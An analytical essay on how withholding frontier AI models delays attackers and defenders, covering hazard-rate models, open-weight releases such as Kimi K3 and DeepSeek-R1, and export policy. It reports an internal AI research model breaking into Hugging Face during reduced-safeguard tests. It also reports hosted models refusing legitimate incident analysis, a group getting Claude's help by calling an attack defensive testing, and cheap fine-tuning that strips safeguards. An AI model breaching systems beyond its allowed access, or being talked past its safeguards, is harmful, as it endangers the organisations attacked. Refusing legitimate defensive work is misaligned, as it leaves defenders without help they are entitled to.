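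Finding planted flaws in a small web application is much easier than taking over a browser. There was a similar gap between easier and harder tasks when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The security company AISLE gave eight other models the piece of code containing a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight recognised the problem, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. However, they did not have to search the whole operating system for it, as an attacker would. Other models could therefore do part of Mythos Preview's work from the start, but it took at least several months for a substitute for all of it to appear.

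By early December, eight months after the announcement, an open model had come close to Mythos Preview on one test, but the evidence did not show that any had matched it overall. If open models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, one should match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

### Several routes to a substitute

Someone who wants a withheld capability can pursue several routes to it at once. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives each route its own hazard rate. If the routes are independent and their rates constant, the time until the first one succeeds has a rate equal to their sum:

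λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

The mean wait is 1/λ. The calculation is the same as for the first leak of a secret program, with routes in place of holders.

Suppose a laboratory could acquire a capability through theft at a rate of 0.1 a year, through distillation at 0.5 and through independent development at 1.0. The total is 1.6 a year, so the mean wait is 1/1.6 years, or 7.5 months. The table shows what happens if a government or company closes some of these routes completely. All the rates are invented.

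| Routes closed | Remaining rate per year | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 7.5 months |
| Theft | 1.5 | 8 months |
| Distillation | 1.1 | 11 months |
| Theft and distillation | 1.0 | 12 months |
| Independent development | 0.6 | 20 months |

Perfect security against theft adds only half a month of delay, because theft would be the laboratory's first successful route in only about one case in 16. A barrier on the fastest route adds much more, but when that route is independent development, the developer of the original model can do little to slow it. Chip controls can slow it, which is one reason to judge the barriers together.

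Guarding weights can still be worthwhile, because the formula ignores any advantage that an exact stolen copy has over an adequate substitute. Theft may also be the main route for a group that can't train models. If such a group's rates are 0.1 a year for theft and 0.02 for all other routes combined, ending theft raises its mean wait from about eight years to fifty.

The constant rates are the least realistic part of Commey's model. In the example, the laboratory has a 12 per cent chance of having a substitute within the first month and a 4 per cent chance of still having none after two years. A laboratory that must first train a better model can hardly finish in a month, so its rate should start near zero and rise as its own research advances. The routes are also linked, since a shortage of chips slows both distillation and independent development. Commey acknowledges that his model leaves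 out such common causes.

### Whom withholding delays

Attackers and defenders may look for substitutes at different speeds. Commey distinguishes sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from the many ordinary organisations that defend themselves. These attackers may be willing to steal weights, use fraudulent accounts or pay resellers, but a hospital probably isn't.

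His condition is that withholding gives sophisticated attackers more access than defenders exactly when their rate, λ_S, is higher than the defenders' rate, λ_D. To show this he calculates each group's expected access over time, counting later access for less:

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Here ρ is the discount rate, which sets how quickly later access loses importance. *A* rises with λ, so the group with the higher rate always has the higher *A*. In his baseline case, ρ is 0.35, and λ is 0.95 a year for attackers (λ_S) and 0.70 for defenders (λ_D), so attackers wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. *A* is 2.09 years for attackers and 1.90 for defenders, which gives attackers an advantage of roughly two months.

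This doesn't mean that the developer should publish the model. Publication would help casual attackers far more than sophisticated attackers or defenders. Casual attackers would misuse a model that was easy to get but wouldn't go to much trouble for it, so their rate of obtaining a substitute may be close to zero, which would give them almost no chance of having one within a year. Sophisticated attackers would gain least from publication, because at the baseline rates they have a 61 per cent chance of a substitute within a year, compared with 50 per cent for defenders.

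Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm casual attackers do, how well defenders use the model, and how bad it is that nobody can recall published weights. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of values for factors like these. Immediate publication with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent, and publication with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. When he narrowed or widened the range of values, the share in which permanent control came out best varied between 8 and 32 per cent.

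He calls his parameters illustrative and did not estimate them from data. The percentages reflect the values he chose to try, so they don't measure how likely each policy is to be right. They show that disputes about withholding often depend on quantities nobody has measured, including how long each group takes to find an adequate substitute.

### Patching before attackers catch up

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start. Such a head start helps only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders complete repairs at a rate of μ a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ_S, and the model becomes public after τ years, Commey's formula for the chance that a defender finishes in time is:

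chance = μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first part is the chance that the defender beats the attacker if the model never becomes public. The second is the chance that one of them finishes before the model becomes public.

In his example, μ is 0.5, λ_S is 4 and τ is one year, so the defender needs two years on average and the attacker three months. The chance that the defender finishes first within that year is 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or 11 per cent. Keeping the model private for ever would hardly help, because 0.5/4.5 is also about 11 per cent. To raise the chance much, the defender has to work faster or something else has to slow the attacker down.

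Defenders' chances of repairing a flaw in time can differ greatly over the same period. Suppose attackers work at the rate of 1.6 from the earlier example and the developer publishes after six months. A browser company that needs a month on average to repair a flaw and send out an update has an 88 per cent chance of finishing in time, while a hospital that needs a year has a 28 per cent chance. Large technology companies dominate the published list of Glasswing's members, and they are probably among the quickest to repair their own products, but their customers still have to install the repairs.

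Finding flaws has become easier than dealing with them. Z.ai said its security tests had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. When it announced GLM-5.3, only 53 of those flaws were public, and it was still notifying the affected projects. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that would check AI-discovered flaws, decide which were most urgent and pass them to the right defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

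### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and other AI files. OpenAI later traced the attack to its own cyber tests, in which models ran with reduced safeguards. An internal research model was mainly responsible.

Hugging Face's staff had to reconstruct what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face blamed safeguards that treated its requests as attacks, but did not name the providers. It completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the evidence from outside AI companies.

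The case supports the worry behind Commey's condition, that restrictions can hinder defenders while attackers continue their attacks. The defenders had paid access to the most capable models but couldn't use them for this task. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only a month earlier. Without it, Hugging Face might have had to use an older open model or persuade a provider to lift its safeguards during an emergency.

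The break-in is less useful as evidence about how quickly attackers find substitutes, because none was needed. The attacker was a model already running inside the laboratory that built it, so limits on customers did not affect what it could do. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the failure was in how OpenAI contained its models, and that such risks get too little attention in rules about public release.

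It also doesn't show that laboratories should publish the models they now withhold. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the best closed American models, but it was good enough to analyse records of an attack. Commey adds that nobody has tested how often hosted models refuse such work, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready to run on one's own computers.

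Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew the broader lesson that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who thinks Delangue is overstating this. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If he is right, equal access to a model would still favour attackers.

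Commey suggests that, as an alternative to publication, a provider could approve certain responders in advance and lift its safeguards for them during a particular incident, in a separate workspace that records everything they do. That would have given Hugging Face the capable model it needed, though the company would still have had to show its evidence to the provider.

### What defenders did with the time

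The best evidence that early access helped comes from a new paper, described in the post that Mediafax reproduces. The paper compares 13 large American companies that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic excludes from Project Glasswing. The 13 disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws after they got the model, or about 36 extra per company each month. The number found by their own security teams rose from about four a month to 32.

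The Chinese companies may be a poor guide to what the 13 would have done without Mythos Preview, because they work under different disclosure rules and have different access to other American models. When the 13 are compared with 26 large companies outside China instead, the increase shrinks to about 40 per cent. Each company started at 29 flaws a month on average, so that is nearly 12 extra per company, or about 150 a month for all 13. Anthropic also chose the 13 companies, and may have chosen those best placed to benefit.

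Even the smaller figure suggests that defenders used the time. Without Mythos Preview, the flaws would probably have stayed in the software longer, and attackers with a later model could have found some of them. But a count of disclosed flaws doesn't show how many users installed the fixes, or whether attackers would have exploited the flaws. Outside researchers paid to find flaws also moved from these companies' software to other companies' products, so part of the gain may have been a change in who found the flaws.

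Defenders got early access to Mythos Preview, while casual attackers without an invitation could not open an account and ask it for an exploit. They could download GLM-5.2 in June, but it was weaker, and running a large model takes equipment and some skill. The restriction probably delayed casual attackers by several months, although no study has counted how many gave up.

Hosted access made determined attackers easier to catch, though it did not keep them out. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organisations, after telling the model that the work was defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report an estimate that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign, which it could hardly have done if the group had been running an open model on its own machines.

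Z.ai, whose models compete partly on openness, also planned to withhold GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Two weeks is too short for most organisations to fix many security vulnerabilities, and Z.ai was selling hosted access during that time, so paying customers could already use the model.

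### What the June order cost

The case for the government's order was much weaker than the case for the companies' own restrictions. The order removed models that defenders were using, and it gave no group a planned head start until the exemptions two weeks later. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. American customers also lost access, although the order was aimed at foreigners.

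The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would exclude most of the laboratories' engineers. That overstates the effect, since many people born abroad have become American citizens. The order could still have kept a large share of researchers from working on their employers' best models.

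Competitors quickly made use of the shutdown. On 13 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it freely, and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser see these as responses to the order. Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight, so the order can only have affected the timing of GLM-5.2's release and how Z.ai advertised it.

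They also report that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise probably came before June, and low prices were a major cause. Monthly figures from before and after the shutdown would be a better test of whether it drove customers away.

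The loss of trust may outlast the order. A foreign bank that lost its model for 19 days has good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, even if it prefers Claude. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries keep such reserves and negotiate guarantees of access. Each organisation that follows this advice can switch more easily the next time Washington restricts a model, which makes the threat of a cut-off less effective.

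American reviews of new models could also encourage a move to open models. The White House has a voluntary framework for checking certain closed frontier models for cyber risk before release, but The Next Web reports that it apparently doesn't yet cover open ones. If the reviews delay closed models, defenders who depend on them will have to wait, while anyone content with slightly older capabilities can download an open model.

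## Models released with open weights

Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-R1 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 and keep them permanently. These releases show how fast a capability spreads when copying is free, and which obstacles to using it remain. They also limit how much other developers' barriers can slow that spread, because an open model may be an adequate substitute for a restricted one.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

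R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. R1 came out four months later, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes it as the first really capable open reasoning model. By comparison, open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

Moonshot offered K3 on its own services for 11 days before publishing the weights. The table compares the two releases. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights.

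| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Weights released | Same day | 27 July 2026 |
| Licence | MIT, which allows almost any use | Moonshot's own, with conditions for large hosts |
| Parameters | 671 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Size of the files | About 700 gigabytes | 1,560 gigabytes |
| Hardware | One server with eight H200 chips | 64 or more AI chips recommended |
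| Outside hosts | Microsoft and Amazon within ten days | Several companies on the day of release |
| Smaller versions from the developer | Six on the same day | None listed |

DeepSeek made R1's smaller versions by distillation, and the smallest could run on a laptop. Within about a week, a small company called Unsloth had compressed the full R1 to 131 gigabytes, which reduced its quality somewhat.

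K3's licence is stricter than R1's. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause about companies that sell hosted access to models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot gave up control over who can have K3 but kept a claim on the money that large hosts make from it. Releasing the weights did not make K3 cheaper to use, at least at first. On the day they came out, OpenRouter listed seven providers of K3, and most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

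### What it takes to run K3

K3 divides most of its parameters among 896 groups, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters, less than 4 per cent, are active at a time. This reduces the computing needed for each token, but the next token may need different experts, so the computer must keep all of them in memory.

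Moonshot stores most of the weights in four bits each, or half a byte, which gives about 1.4 terabytes. The rest of the file holds parts that need greater precision. Eight H200s have only about 1.1 terabytes of memory. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* cites Moonshot's recommendation of 64 or more chips working as one system. Hyperstack, which rents out chips, concluded before the release that a single eight-chip server would not be enough. That conclusion may be too strong, because Dell lists a server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips as compatible with K3, and eight of those have more than two terabytes of memory. A small group could probably run K3 on one such server, though not quickly for many users at once.

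If each chip rents for $4 an hour, 64 chips cost $256 an hour, or about $187,000 a month. The same money would buy over 12 billion tokens of K3's output from a host, ignoring input charges. Renting the hardware therefore makes sense mainly for very heavy users and for those who don't want a host to see their requests, who include hospitals, law firms and criminals. A criminal group that needs K3 for one afternoon could rent 64 chips for about $1,000, if it had the skill to set them up and found a rental company that asked few questions.

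Moonshot also reduced the skill required to host its model. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the company published some of its own software for running the model efficiently and operating AI agents at scale. A new host could otherwise have spent weeks writing such software.

The hardware barrier also falls as smaller models improve. Less than seven months after the first R1 was released, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b nearly matched its score on Epoch AI's index. gpt-oss-120b runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while R1 would need at least nine such chips to hold its weights. If the number of chips needed for K3's level of performance also fell ninefold every seven months, it would drop to seven by February 2027 and one by September. The monthly rent would drop from $187,000 to about $20,000 and then to $3,000. The real fall could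 be much slower, because this estimate extrapolates from one pair of models and compares the minimum hardware for R1 with the recommended hardware for K3.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year (*Open-weight models*). Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the hosted price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

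### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag for open-weight models in 2026 is the average of the daily lags from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. That day's lag is the number of days since that date. To allow for error in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It treated an older leader as not significantly better if the open-weight model beat it in at least 5 per cent of the resamples.

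This is a generous test. If Epoch had required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. That beat OpenAI's GPT-5, which had scored 150.0, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already passed K2.6's level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5. On this stricter test, K2.6 was five months behind at release. By 28 May, with no better open model available, the lag had grown to more than six months. The lag keeps growing until someone releases a better open model, so the average depends on how often developers release models as well as on how good those models are.

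Epoch earlier estimated the gap at three months, or about seven points on its index, for January 2023 to October 2025. The 2026 gap was eight points, with a likely range of seven to eleven, so the apparent widening may be noise. Other measures give similar results for public tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

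Private tests suggest a longer lag. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. This is possibly because open developers train harder for well-known tests. The private figure may be too high, because testers often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and some hosts run open models badly. Epoch leaves out models without enough public results, and closed developers don't always release their best models, so open models trail the laboratories' internal systems by more than any of these figures.

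K3 came out after the period Epoch studied. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, thought K3 had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months. But Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend, which suggests steady progress rather than a sudden jump. As of late November 2026, Epoch's May figure was still its latest general estimate. Its newer results cover single skills. For example, the lag was about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs.

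### A ceiling on other developers' delays

Once an adequate open model exists, no other developer's restriction can delay anyone who is able to run it. An actor's wait for a capability is then:

wait = min(*T*, *R* + *c*)

*T* is how long the actor would take to get the capability by other routes, such as theft, resold accounts or its own research. *R* is the time until somebody publishes an adequate open model, and *c* is the time the actor then needs to get the other things required to use it, such as chips and engineers. Commey treats the delay between a release and its effective use in the same way.

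Suppose a developer withholds a capability and an adequate open model appears after six months. The other figures in this table are invented too.

| Actor | Wait by other routes (*T*) | Time to get complements (*c*) | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | 5 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| Medium-sized company | 5 years | 1 month | 7 months |
| Person with a gaming computer | For ever | 12 months | 18 months |

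The open release makes no difference to the state laboratory, which already has the capability. It cuts the company's wait by more than four years. The individual waits only six months if a host will serve them, and otherwise must wait until a smaller model can do the same job at home. Hosts can refuse customers and keep records, much as the original developer could, but someone refused by one host can try another.

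An open model limits the delay from higher access costs only for tasks it can do adequately. K3 was close to the frontier in coding but well short of it in hacking, so it limited the delay for programmers more than for attackers. Even so, defenders may have little time once they publish a security fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at about $1,000 per exploit.

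Open releases limit how long higher access costs can delay the spread of a capability, but other barriers can extend that limit. Most of the leading open models come from Chinese laboratories that also face chip controls and blocks on distillation. If those barriers delay Moonshot's next model by three months, everyone waiting for it waits three months longer. If the leading open developers stopped publishing their models, the limit would disappear for new capabilities.

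The main barrier for many countries is still access to the other resources needed to run a model, such as chips and data centres. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those countries had AI chips in them. The United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters, and China had about 15 per cent. People elsewhere can rent foreign chips or use small models, but a government that wants to run a model the size of K3 in its own country may find the hardware harder to get than the weights, which are free to download.

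Complements also affect whether a release helps defenders or attackers more. Commey varied how long each group took to put a published model to use. Immediate release with safeguards did better than a head start for selected defenders only if defenders in general were quicker than sophisticated attackers. Paying for a hospital's servers and technical staff might therefore matter as much as giving it the weights.

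A developer's safeguards do less to slow people down. Gomes reports UK AISI's finding that training an open model on a few dozen examples can remove its safeguards in minutes. Some closed models are vulnerable too. Researchers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents by retraining it on ten examples through a service available to customers.

Safeguards on closed models can also make an open substitute more attractive to honest users. On Moonshot's set of 80 coding tasks, including some security work, Claude Fable 5 refused one task and passed 13 to a fallback model, while GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked ten. Fable still scored 76.9, compared with 72.9 for K3 and 64.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot designed and ran the test, but the interruptions suggest that restrictions can reduce a closed model's practical lead.

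### Where people use DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot is free, so most of its users never download the weights. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimates the share of a country's people who use AI. Multiplying that by DeepSeek's share of the country's chatbot market gives a rough estimate of how many people there use the chatbot.

| Country | People who use AI, second half of 2025 | DeepSeek's market share | Implied share of people who use DeepSeek |
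|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16.3% | 89% | 14.5% |
| Belarus | 8.4% | 56% | 4.7% |
| Russia | 8.0% | 43% | 3.4% |
| Cuba | 6.1% | 49% | 3.0% |

The last column assumes that market share measures users, which may not be exactly true. Even so, a high share of a small market can mean few people. It is hard to tell how many more people would use AI if American companies served these countries. In Ukraine, where ChatGPT is available, 9.0 per cent of people used AI, barely more than in Russia, which suggests that exclusion hardly reduced AI use in Russia. In Kazakhstan, where ChatGPT is also available, the figure was 13.7 per cent, which suggests that exclusion reduced Russian use by about two-fifths. Neither country is a close match for Russia, and Ukraine was at war.

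Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. American chatbots are available in most African countries, so exclusion can't explain the difference, but DeepSeek requires no payment card and Huawei helped to promote it. Microsoft's figures for Africa are rough. It bases them on data from its own products, adjusted for differences between countries. It gives 12 West African countries exactly the same rate of AI use, 9.3 per cent, probably because it estimated them as a group.

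The economic value of use also differs between models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding tasks that increased Anthropic's revenue. "Nobody" is an exaggeration, but a count of chatbot users misses this difference.

Traffic on OpenRouter, where Chinese open models led in 2026, comes closer to measuring paid work. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to compare models or save money, while large companies usually buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Suppose American models handle 100 units of traffic worldwide, two through OpenRouter, and Chinese open models handle ten, three through OpenRouter. The Chinese models then have 60 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic but 9 per cent of the total. OpenRouter's figures are more useful for showing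 when its customers switch models.

### Do restrictions push users to Chinese models?

Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves people to informal channels, foreign clouds and providers outside Western rules, where nobody can audit what they do. Gomes cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools, and a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Both cases show people evading restrictions, which supports part of the argument, but neither shows them moving to Chinese models, and the smugglers' customers wanted American chips.

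DeepSeek's popularity in Russia and Belarus, which American companies exclude, is better evidence that restrictions push users to Chinese models than its growth in Africa, which suggests that many people would have chosen a free Chinese chatbot anyway. American restrictions therefore probably send the most users to Chinese models where they block all American models and a free Chinese one is available. If a restriction only withholds the newest model, most customers can still use an older American one, which may be good enough.

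A ban on publishing American weights would hardly have delayed anyone who wanted the strongest open model in spring 2026, because that model was Chinese. Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 151.6 and 149.9 on Epoch's index, while gpt-oss-120b, one of the best-known American open models, scored 140.8. A ban would have left companies that wanted an American open model with fewer choices. Chinese developers took the lead while American companies were free to publish, so a ban can't have caused it.

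### Washington and Beijing on open weights

The US and Chinese governments were both promoting open models in July 2026. According to Commey's summary of their policies, the United States supported open-weight models, access to compute and private infrastructure, while China supported Chinese models, shared data platforms and open-source projects. The United States has put its main controls on chips instead, and even its abandoned AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict open weights.

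A rule that singled out open models by training compute could easily miss important ones. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and this presumption places extra duties on the developer. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5, 4.4 × 10²⁴ for GLM-4.7 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2, all below the threshold. K3 is much larger. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, it would exceed the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training, a plausible amount for a model of its size.

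Gomes would leave the weights open and control the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running and an international body loosely modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. The barrier would then be on hardware, which people need to run the model but can't copy. This would work much better for a model that needs 64 chips in a data centre than for one that runs on a gaming computer. Gomes acknowledges that older chips lack these features and that the approach raises civil liberties problems.

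The US government also has little direct power over what Chinese companies publish. It could forbid Americans to host or use Chinese models, but the files would remain available elsewhere. The Chinese government, by contrast, could tell Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai to keep their next models closed. Those companies would then lose some of the foreign users they gained through open releases, and American companies could delay the spread of frontier capabilities for longer by withholding their own models.
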